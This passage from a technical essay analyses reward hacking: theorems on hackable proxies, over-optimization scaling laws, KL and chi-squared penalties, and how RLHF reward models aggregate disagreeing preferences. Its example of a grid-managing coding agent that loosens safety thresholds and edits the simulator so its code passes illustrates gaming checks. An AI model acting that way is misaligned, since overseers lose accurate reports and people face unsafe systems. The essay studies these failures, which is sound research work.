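which is linear in the visit counts. For the cleaning robot, the visit counts are the three cleaning probabilities, so each policy is a point in a cube. A reward is an arrow, and a policy's return measures how far its point lies in the direction of the arrow. If two arrows point in different directions, some small step goes forwards along one and backwards along the other. Starting from a probability of 0.5 for each room, the robot could raise the attic to 0.55 and lower the kitchen to 0.4. The proxy rises from 1 to 1.05 and the true reward falls from 1.5 to 1.45. In an open set, every small step is available, so the only way to rule out such steps is for the rewards to rank all policies identically.

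Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem. The set of policies within any fixed margin of the proxy's best score contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies. For example, a robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen scores 2 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen but skips the attic and the bedroom 5% of the time each scores 1.9 on the proxy and 2.9 on the true reward.

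The theorem does not strictly cover most real networks. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of preceding text and next token, so the policies it can produce don't fill an open set. But the same argument works with parameters. If the gradients of the proxy and the true value point in different directions at some setting of the parameters, some small change from that setting raises one and lowers the other.

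### Why finite sets are different

If the robot has only a finite list of policies, it can't change its policy in arbitrarily small steps, and there are usually safe proxies that are not equivalent to the true reward. We can find one by gradually rotating the true reward's vector toward the opposite direction and stopping when two policies that it ranked differently first become tied. Such a tie must occur because a full turn would reverse every ranking, and two policies must tie before their ranking reverses. The resulting proxy no longer distinguishes between the tied policies, but it doesn't reverse any of the true reward's rankings.

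For example, suppose the only three policies are to clean the attic, clean the bedroom, or do nothing. If cleaning the attic is worth 2 and cleaning the bedroom is worth 1, the policies have true values of 2, 1 and 0. A proxy that values both rooms at 1 gives them values of 1, 1 and 0. This proxy is safe on these three policies, but it would be hackable if it valued the bedroom even slightly more than the attic.

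The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. Suppose three policies clean only the attic, with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1. A proxy that gives the attic a positive reward ranks them correctly, a negative reward reverses the ranking, and a reward of zero makes every policy tie. These are the only possible cases, so a safe proxy must either give the correct ranking or make every policy tie. Any two policies lie on a line, so the original theorem fails whenever there are only two.

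### Will training find the exploit?

A proxy is hackable if it and the true objective rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, which doesn't mean that training will find those policies. The definition also covers harmless cases. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would score badly on clean dishes and very well on true value. That possibility makes the proxy hackable, but training on clean dishes won't produce that robot. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and cite 2022 experiments by Pan and others in which optimizing deliberately flawed proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

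*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hackability in a way that is closer to what developers fear. It considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and calls such a proxy hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true value than the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy cleans each room half the time, for a true value of 1.5. The attic-and-bedroom proxy is then safe, because all of its optimal policies have a true value of at least 2. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict and proves that, under its assumptions, the rewards it repairs are not hackable in this sense.

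### Proxies that leave something out

The cleaning robot gains nothing by neglecting the kitchen, but neglect is more dangerous when it frees resources for something the proxy rewards. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the world as a list of attributes that people want more of. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a shared constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits how high the attributes can be together, because C rises with every attribute. The proxy rises with some attributes and ignores the rest. In one example, a recommendation system's proxy counts ad revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being.

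They first prove that if optimization settles on a state, every attribute the objective ignores is at its lowest possible value in that state. Otherwise the system could lower an ignored attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one the objective rewards.

This may or may not be a disaster. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two attributes, x and y, where the true value is x + y and the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The table extends this example, starting from x = y = 3.

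| What the system does | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Maximizes true value | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| Maximizes x, with a floor of 0 for y | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| Maximizes x, with a floor of −10 for y | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |
| Maximizes x while holding y at 3 | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Maximizes 9x + y, with a floor of 0 for y | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −10 lets the system gain 0.07 in x but lowers y by 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition under which such losses have no limit. Suppose that, ignoring the floors, the states that satisfy the constraint and have true value at least u form a closed and bounded set for every u. Then for any incomplete proxy and any u, a low enough floor under an attribute the proxy omits guarantees that optimization eventually takes true value below u. The converse also holds. Roughly,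 the condition means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world infeasible or undesirable. Diminishing returns or rising costs usually produce this.

An imperfect objective can be safe to optimize without limit when tradeoffs are constant. If the constraint is x + y ≤ 5 and true value is x + 2y, a system that maximizes only y also maximizes true value, because a unit of x uses as many resources as a unit of y and is worth half as much.

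The result assumes that sacrificing an attribute the objective ignores always frees something useful. If unhappy users left the platform, ad revenue would fall, so a system that maximized revenue would have an incentive to protect users' well-being.

Including every attribute in the proxy isn't enough to make it safe either. In the last row of the table, the proxy includes y but gives it too little weight, and true value still falls below its starting point. Cross and colleagues prove that there are harmful proxies that reduce true value below a chosen level no matter which optimizer is used.

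### Does the loss have to be unbounded?

Neth argues that the closed-and-bounded condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it covers only what would happen if floors were low enough. For example, starting from x = y = 2 with a floor of 0, maximizing x raises true value from 4 to 4.25. The condition is also too strong because it excludes any measure of value that has a lower limit. Applying the logistic function to x + y creates such a limit, so the condition no longer holds, even though the ranking of states and the system's behavior stay the same.

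Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Under Minimal Balance, every best feasible state keeps some ignored attribute above its floor, so no state that maximizes the proxy is best. Under Actual Balance, some ignored attribute is above its floor today, and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Optimizing the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds if the starting state is x = y = 3 but fails if it is x = y = 2.

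These conditions are an improvement because they require knowing only how states rank, or only which states are best. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, given the first theorem's result that ignored attributes end at their floors. The hard part is determining whether a particular proxy satisfies Actual Balance. Like the original theorem, it describes where optimization ends, not how soon harm begins.

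Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The system could hold the ignored attributes constant, as in the fifth row of the table, so that every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. People could also update the proxy regularly. If the system might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. If it never wastes any, a proxy built from the attributes that currently matter most, relative to the resources they use, guarantees improvement for small changes. The remedies can be combined by having the system trade the most valuable attribute against the least valuable one, hold everything else fixed and keep updating the pair. It then converges to the best state, provided that the functions for value and resource use are suitably curved.

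Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, when they used a proxy because measurement was difficult. Neth proposes the more modest approach of stopping the system whenever things are visibly getting worse, which requires only knowing the direction of change and being able to switch the system off.

### Evaluations that cover only part of the work

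Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion from five axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny. The axioms are that quality has several dimensions, that an evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has, that agents respond to evaluation, that resources are finite, and that adding tools creates new dimensions because the tools interact. They conclude from the first four that an agent puts too little effort into the dimensions that aren't evaluated, which reduces true value.

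The proof also assumes that the agent acts as if it gives an evaluated dimension the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, where r is its weight in the evaluation, w is its true weight and λ is between 0 and 1. An unevaluated dimension gets only (1 − λ)w. Suppose an assistant divides 100 units of effort between clarity, which the evaluation covers, and accuracy, which it doesn't. Both have a true weight of 1, r is 1 for clarity, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. An even split gives the best total quality, 14.1. At λ = 0.5, the assistant spends 80 units on clarity and 20 on accuracy, for a total of 13.4. At λ = 0.9, the split is about 99 to 1, and the total is 10.9.

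So the result assumes that the evaluation gives no weight to some valued dimension, which is a stronger assumption than the evaluation having fewer dimensions. A single score equal to clarity plus accuracy has only one dimension, but maximizing it still gives the even split. Wang and Huang reply to this kind of objection that a single score loses most of the information about quality and lets an agent optimize in only one direction. But true value is also a single number in their model, so optimizing in one direction is enough if it is the right direction, though finding it may be very hard.

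Their result about tools has a similar weakness. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would then fall from 91% coverage to 10%. Their model does not support their conclusion that hacking becomes more severe without bound. With equal weights and λ = 0.5, the shortfall in total quality peaks at 5.7% when the evaluation covers a third of the dimensions, then shrinks towards zero as coverage approaches zero. With no evaluation at all, the agent would give every dimension the weight (1 − λ)w and so divide its effort in the right proportions.

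The model takes it for granted that training finds the exploit, since the agent's effort is by assumption the exact optimum for its weights.

### Objectives that judge only outcomes

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how much people would have to tell a very capable system for its proxy to be safe. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the system achieves them. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and earns reward for avoiding outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes.

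They define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. A policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward is usually useless but harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. A capable agent that maximizes an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world in ways that people would hate. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold t between these two levels. Let q be the average true reward from maximizing the best reward chosen without information, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the highest average probability, over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must then carry at least

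(1/p)·[t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. The bracket reflects the cost of identifying a safe outcome. The factor 1/p appears because any particular safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so the designer has to identify many alternatives.

With t = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, which is only about 290 megabytes. Choosing between two options conveys at most one bit, so providing that much information would take at least 2.3 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest millions or billions of terabytes for the coding agent, because they suppose that specifying even one outcome might take terabytes.

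The theorem depends mostly on its assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical one. A second theorem lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between them, and p then becomes the chance that at least one outcome in a group is attainable. Marklund and colleagues argue that this chance is still tiny if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If each outcome is attainable independently of the others, the bound can be much smaller. For example, a group of a billion outcomes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, has a 63% chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, which reduces the bound to about 4 bits.

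Here too, the agent is assumed to find the exploit, because it knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy exactly. Marklund and colleagues note that current systems usually stop learning before deployment and don't explicitly optimize an objective afterwards, so whether those systems are safe is a separate question.

### Right rewards in a wrong world

An objective can also be wrong because the system is trained in an inaccurate simulation. The simulation determines which cases training averages over, so it is part of the objective even if the reward is perfect. A learned world model predicts the next state from the current state and action. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls such a model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality.

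For finite numbers of states and actions, the paper proves that on any set of policies containing an open set, a world model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or either simulated or real return is the same for every policy. The earlier proof doesn't carry over, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. Return is a smooth function of the policy's action probabilities, however, so the new proof compares the gradients of simulated and real return. If the gradients ever point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. If they always point the same way, the two returns rank policies identically. The same argument works for wrong rewards, so it also proves the hackability theorem.

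The result again depends on being able to vary the policy in every direction. When the rewards are wrong, restricting the choice to a finite list of policies guarantees that safe proxies exist again, as long as the visit counts don't lie on a line, but there is no such guarantee when the world model is wrong. In the paper's counterexample, each of two states has one action that earns 1 and one that earns 0. One policy always picks the rewarding action, another does so in only one state, and a third never does. The policies rank in that order under every possible world model, so no safe model ranks them differently.

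Nothing exploits the model in this example, and other finite cases do have safe but imperfect models. Suppose a robot must choose one of three corridors, which lead to its destination 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. A model that puts the chances at 90%, 50% and 50% wrongly treats the last two corridors as equal, but it never ranks a worse corridor above a better one. It is an open question which finite cases allow such models.

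Accepting small errors brings back a general guarantee. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the model's predictions and the real transition probabilities, meaning the most by which they can disagree about the chance of any event after one action. If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

then no pair of policies exists that the model and reality rank in opposite orders by more than ε each. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11, so planning is safe in this sense for discount factors up to about 0.91. Reducing δ to 0.0001 raises H only to 101, so a model that is a hundred times as accurate allows planning about nine times as far ahead.

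## Does weaker optimization repair a wrong objective?

Since nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable, developers usually limit how strongly they optimize it. They stop training early, penalize distance from the reference policy, or sample a few answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. These limits often help, but over-optimization is not a fault in the optimizer, as an example with three kinds of answer shows.

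| Answer | Share under the reference policy | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 2 | −1 |

Under a KL penalty the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β), so the effect of any β can be calculated exactly.

| β | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
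| 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.99 |

Each of these policies is the exact optimum for its β, so the optimizer makes no errors. If we correct the exploit's score to −1, lowering β can never reduce true value, because the derivative of average reward with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward, which is never negative. The corrected reward gives a true value of 1.00 at β = 0.1, while the wrong reward gives at most 0.49 at any β.

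### Measured over-optimization

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimized policies against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

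They used two methods, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold score. The fitted curves are

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b (α and β in the original) differ between methods and reward models. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then fitted new data up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They warn that the other formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

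Under best-of-n, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks, compared with e² (about 7.4) times under reinforcement learning. Later accounts sometimes confuse the two shapes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) gives the reinforcement-learning curve a term proportional to −KL, which is the best-of-n shape. For the same peak, that version would predict the gain to disappear too early.

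Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given divergence. It made training converge sooner, so it acted like early stopping, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

The proxies were wrong because of limited model capacity and data. Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to better gold scores, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. Policy training then uses the finished reward model as its objective, so a shortfall in reward learning becomes a flaw in the objective, which a better policy optimizer can't fix.

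Random error in the proxy does not explain the decline by itself. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, a fixed share of every proxy gain carries over to the gold score (half, if the variances are equal). The gold score then rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are better may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

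DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the curve Gao and colleagues had used for reinforcement learning also fitted the win rates of DPO and similar methods. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the tradeoff between divergence and win rate but did not remove over-optimization, and may have made it worse.

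### Does true value turn only once?

Best-of-n needs no training, so a developer can adjust the strength of optimization by changing n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem about methods that shift probability steadily towards higher proxy scores as their strength increases. If true value is bounded, its average either always moves in one direction as strength increases or turns exactly once, from rising to falling or from falling to rising. If average true value rose at first, early stopping would be simple, because it would never recover once it started to fall.

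The theorem is false as stated. For a counterexample, let u be an answer's proxy rank among the reference policy's answers, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let its true value be 100u − 180u² + 95u³. The average true value is 13.75 at n = 1, rises to 14.67 at n = 2, falls to 13.98 at n = 9 and then rises towards 15. The proof fails because it applies a theorem about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

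For best-of-n, a stronger assumption repairs the result: true value must itself rise and then fall as proxy rank increases. Write U(u) for the true value at rank u. Integration by parts shows that the slope of the average with respect to n is

∫ U′(u)·(−log u)·uⁿ du

Suppose U increases up to rank c and decreases after it. Dividing the integral by cⁿ does not change its sign. As n grows, (u/c)ⁿ shrinks for ranks below c, where the contributions are positive, and grows for ranks above c, where they are negative. The slope can therefore change sign only once, from positive to negative.

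Suppose, for example, that an answer's true value equals its proxy rank, scaled from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of answers are worthless. If the answer with the highest proxy score is chosen from n answers, its average true value is 0.45 at n = 1, 0.62 at n = 4 and 0.07 at n = 50. Early stopping works here, but the proxy score rises throughout, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. The method that Khalaf and colleagues propose for choosing n needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, and it finds only the best value of n. A developer who used the same sample to learn that the top 5% were worthless could discard them, and the average true value would then approach 0.95 as n grew.

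In experiments with small language models, some proxies conflicted with the gold reward from the start, so the best choice was not to optimize at all.

### When a KL penalty costs almost nothing

Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability onto outputs that the reference policy gives once in a million answers, and otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is

0.01·log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats

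At β = 0.1, the penalty for this is 0.008 points, so the move raises the penalized score if those outputs score more than 0.82 points above average. If the reward model scores them 10,000 points too high, the average proxy score rises by 100. True value may hardly change, because the policy behaves as before 99% of the time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) turns this into a theorem. It writes the proxy as true value plus an error, and calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every positive a. If the proxy is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target score and any positive limit on KL divergence from that policy, some policy has an average proxy score above the target and stays within the limit. The proof raises the chance of a score above t to c/t, which raises the average score by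 about c or more, and then lets t grow so that the KL divergence approaches zero.

Suppose c = 10. The table compares an error whose chance of exceeding t is t⁻³ with one whose chance is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Probability moved above it | KL divergence, heavy tail (t⁻³) | KL divergence, light tail (e^(−t)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

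A policy needs at least 7.6 nats to gain 10 points with the light tail, but with the heavy tail the number of nats needed falls towards zero.

The "catastrophic Goodhart" theorem establishes a milder failure than its name suggests. If true value has a light tail, a policy close to the reference policy in KL divergence has about the same average true value, so the proxy gain is worthless rather than harmful. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find a policy with this proxy gain. An output with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear among 100,000 samples, and reinforcement learning cannot reinforce outputs it never samples.

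Light tails help a lot if the error X is also independent of true value U. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability by exp((U + X)/β), which is exp(U/β)·exp(X/β). Under independence, the factor exp(X/β) doesn't affect the distribution of true value, so that distribution is the same as if training had used the right reward with the same β. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if true value has no upper limit, it grows without limit as β approaches zero. This result requires a tail that falls faster than every exponential, as the normal distribution's does. With a tail of e^(−t), the penalized objective has no maximum once β is 1 or less.

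Without independence, the protection can fail even if the proxy is right on average at every level of true value. Suppose true value has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is exact except for answers with true value between −2 and −1, where it adds mean-zero normal noise with variance 4. The highest proxy scores then come almost entirely from the noisy answers. If a system accepts only answers above a proxy threshold, the average true value of the accepted answers approaches −1 as the threshold rises, while randomly chosen answers average 0.

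Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model overrated. The highest-scoring sequence was about 1.9 points above average, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.02 points. This is good evidence about those models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. Since over-optimization also occurs with light-tailed rewards, they suspect that it results from dependence between error and true value.

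Clipping the reward to a fixed range removes the unlimited gains. If scores must lie between 0 and 10, moving 1% of the probability can raise the average by at most 0.1. But the three-answer example already has such limits, and its true value still fell to −0.99. Clipping can also make the objective worse. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose clipped reward would no longer reflect the full size of very large gains and losses.

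### Penalties on χ² divergence

The χ² divergence reacts much more strongly to rare outputs that become common. It is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

Moving 1% of the probability onto one-in-a-million outputs gives a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats but a χ² divergence of about 100. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, KL falls from 1.06 to 0.0003, while χ² rises from about 10,000 to 100 million. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of any quantity changes by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the reference policy. So at a given χ², a heavy-tailed error with finite variance can do only limited damage.

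*Correlated Proxies* uses this to guarantee an improvement in true value. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and σ the standard deviation of the proxy. The method maximizes

average proxy reward − σ√(1 − ρ²)·√χ²

In the three-answer example, ρ is 0.95, and the formula gives √χ² a weight of 0.094. With that weight, the best policy gives good answers 95.7% of the time and the exploit 4.3% of the time, for a true value of 0.91. No KL penalty did better than 0.49, so a high correlation guarantees little by itself. A tenth of the √χ² weight would make the optimal policy always give the exploit, and in practice a developer has to estimate ρ without knowing the true reward.

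For agents that act over many steps, *Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to the states and actions that a policy visits, not just to its choice of action in each state, because one unusual action can lead an agent to states it would otherwise never reach. In the paper's tests, penalizing visits led to higher true reward in every environment. Using χ² instead of KL often raised it further and made the results less sensitive to the penalty's exact weight.

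Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead choose the policy that does best under the worst true reward with a given correlation. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let p be the new policy's average proxy reward. The true reward is then ρ times the proxy plus a part that is uncorrelated with it, and its average is at least

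ρp − √(1 − ρ²)·√(χ² − p²)

Subtracting p² limits the penalty to changes in behaviour that the rise in the proxy does not account for. For the policy with a true value of 0.91, this formula guarantees an improvement of 0.81 over the reference policy, which equals the actual improvement. The guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* is 0.67. In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case rewards than the earlier method. Neither guarantee covers a policy that does things the reference policy never does, since the correlation provides no information about the reward for those things.

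### Low error before optimization, high regret after

Developers normally check a reward model on held-out answers, but a good result does not ensure a good policy. The test averages over answers from one distribution, and optimization then changes that distribution. Fluri, Lang and others conclude in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

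Suppose the reference policy gives ordinary answers worth 0 about 90% of the time and good answers worth 10 about 10% of the time. Once in a million answers, it produces gibberish worth 0. The reward model scores the gibberish at 100 and every other answer correctly. Its average error over the reference policy's answers is only 0.0001 points, but a policy that exactly maximizes its score always produces gibberish and has a regret of 10.

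A KL penalty can't make up for the error in this reward model. At β = 5, the optimal policy still gives gibberish almost every time. At β = 10, gibberish falls to about 2%, but good answers rise only from 10% to 23%, because a penalty strong enough to limit the effect of the error also limits real improvement. The best β gives an average true value of 2.4 out of 10.

A small enough average error guarantees low regret if the test data cover every possible answer. If every answer has a probability of at least p in the test data, an average error of ε means that no single error exceeds ε/p, so regret is at most 2ε/p. If p is one in a million, guaranteeing regret below 1 requires an average error below 0.0000005. For language models, most possible answers are far rarer than one in a million, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

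Fresh data can correct the errors that optimization exposes. Gao and colleagues consider training a new reward model after each of k rounds. If a and b stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up to d, the final gold score is b·d·log k higher than with a single round. They did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that adds a learned correction to a hand-written reward. People compare the behaviour of the policy trained on the current reward with that of a reference policy, so their comparisons focus on whatever the optimizer has just exploited. The method keeps the correction small where the original reward already matches people's preferences, and otherwise tends to lower the score of the behaviour they rejected. On a set of reward-hacking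 tests, it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. In the gibberish example, correcting a single score would raise the achievable true value from 2.4 to almost 10.

### When the recipe is at fault

Learning a reward and then optimizing it can fail even when the data contain enough information to succeed. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a system that draws several answers from a reference policy and must pick an acceptable one. Its training data consist of prompts, each with several sampled answers labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

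In one of their examples, made concrete here by adding answer lengths, each prompt has 101 possible answers, ordered from shortest to longest. Answers up to some limit are acceptable and longer ones are not, but the limit varies between prompts with no pattern, from 1 to 100. The reference policy gives the longest acceptable answer half the time and the shortest unacceptable one the other half.

A learned reward that marks each answer as 1 or 0 is almost no use on a new prompt. To choose correctly, it has to switch from 1 to 0 exactly at the limit, which can't be inferred from the training data. If the system breaks ties at random, its chance of choosing correctly is at most 50.5%, however many prompts it has trained on. Drawing more answers doesn't help, and neither does weaker optimization, since an answer picked at random is right half the time.

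Yet the problem is easy, because the shorter of the two answers is always acceptable. Hanneke and colleagues propose a method that learns to compare answers instead of scoring them. It takes a random pair from each labelled set of answers, keeps the pair if exactly one answer is acceptable, and learns to predict which one. Given a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates and returns the one with the most wins. Suppose at least one candidate is acceptable and B are not. If the method picks the acceptable answer in every mixed pair, each acceptable answer wins at least B comparisons and each unacceptable one wins at most B − 1, so the method returns an acceptable answer.

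The failure depends on the reward being binary. A score that decreased with length would also solve the example, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning real-valued rewards can always match the tournament.

Changing the method does not remove every limit. Hanneke and colleagues define the alignment dimension of a set of possible reward functions as the largest number of answer pairs for which the set allows every combination of winners. In the length example it is zero, because the longer answer can never be the only acceptable one. They prove that if the dimension is finite, the tournament succeeds with enough data and candidates, provided the reference policy has at least some fixed chance of giving an acceptable answer to each prompt. If the dimension is infinite, no method can guarantee success from a finite amount of data.

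## What does a single reward do with people who disagree?

Most of the failures described so far could happen even if everyone wanted the same thing. Real comparisons come from many people, and when their preferences conflict, no single reward can match them all. Fitting a single reward to their comparisons works like an election in which the loss function determines the voting rule. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, has impossibility theorems that several researchers have applied to RLHF.

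### The Bradley–Terry loss counts average wins

Take a single prompt under ideal conditions. Let D(z) be the share of response z among the sampled responses, and let P(y, z) be the probability that a random person prefers y to z. Both responses in a comparison are independent draws from D. The Borda score of y is its average win rate,

Borda(y) = Σ D(z)·P(y, z)

where the sum runs over all responses z, and comparing y with itself counts as half a win. The reward that minimizes the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by this score. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that takes three steps.

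For one pair (y, z), let d = r(y) − r(z). The loss is −P(y, z)·log σ(d) − (1 − P(y, z))·log σ(−d), and its slope with respect to d is σ(d) − P(y, z). The loss therefore falls as d rises until the predicted win rate σ(d) matches the real one, P(y, z).

Raising r(y) changes y's lead over every other response at once. At the minimum, the slopes for all of y's comparisons must cancel out, so

Σ D(z)·σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z)·P(y, z) = Borda(y)

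The fitted reward can be wrong about individual pairs, but it gets every response's average win rate right.

The average win rate that the model predicts for a response with reward t is f(t) = Σ D(z)·σ(t − r(z)). The function f is the same for all responses and always increases with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

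Zermelo found the equation in the middle step of the proof in 1929. The proof does not assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Because the result holds under ideal conditions, ranking by Borda score is a property of the objective, and more data or a larger network only brings a reward model closer to that ranking. The one gap is that a response that never loses would get an infinite reward. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) closes this gap by adding a small penalty λ on large rewards. The equation becomes Borda(y) = λr(y) + f(r(y)), and its right side still increases with r(y).

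The proof requires every response to be compared against the same mix of other responses. If developers compare some pairs more often than D implies, each response has its own version of f, and the ranking can differ from the one given by the Borda scores.

### When the majority's first choice loses

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people like red best, then green, then blue. The other three like blue best, then red, then green.

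| | Wins against red | Wins against green | Wins against blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five people rank blue first, and blue is a Condorcet winner because it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But red has the highest Borda score and therefore the highest reward. Solving the equations gives red a reward 0.31 higher than blue's, which implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three colours equally often, the optimal policy answers "red" about 95% of the time.

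Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard this as a failure, but that depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose that everyone's first choice is worth 1 to them and their last choice 0. If second choices are worth 0.9, red averages 0.94 and blue 0.6, so red is the better answer. If second choices are worth 0.1, red averages only 0.46. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that favours compromises over options that divide people, and they mention the classic objection that it rewards blandness. (How much value a method can lose by not knowing the strength of preferences is the subject of work on distortion.)

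### The sample of responses affects the winner

Without green, blue would have beaten red with 60% of the votes. Green can't win, but it helps red more than blue, because red beats it five to nothing and blue beats it only three to two. If green makes up a share g of the sampled responses, red's Borda score minus blue's is 0.5g − 0.1, so red wins when green's share is above 20% and blue wins when it is below.

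Near-duplicates can therefore change which answer wins. Suppose the data contain five phrasings of "red", five of "blue" and two of "green". Green's share is 17%, so blue wins. Adding a third phrasing of "green" raises its share to 23%, and red wins, although nobody's preferences have changed. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of versions of each answer in the data can be largely an accident of sampling.

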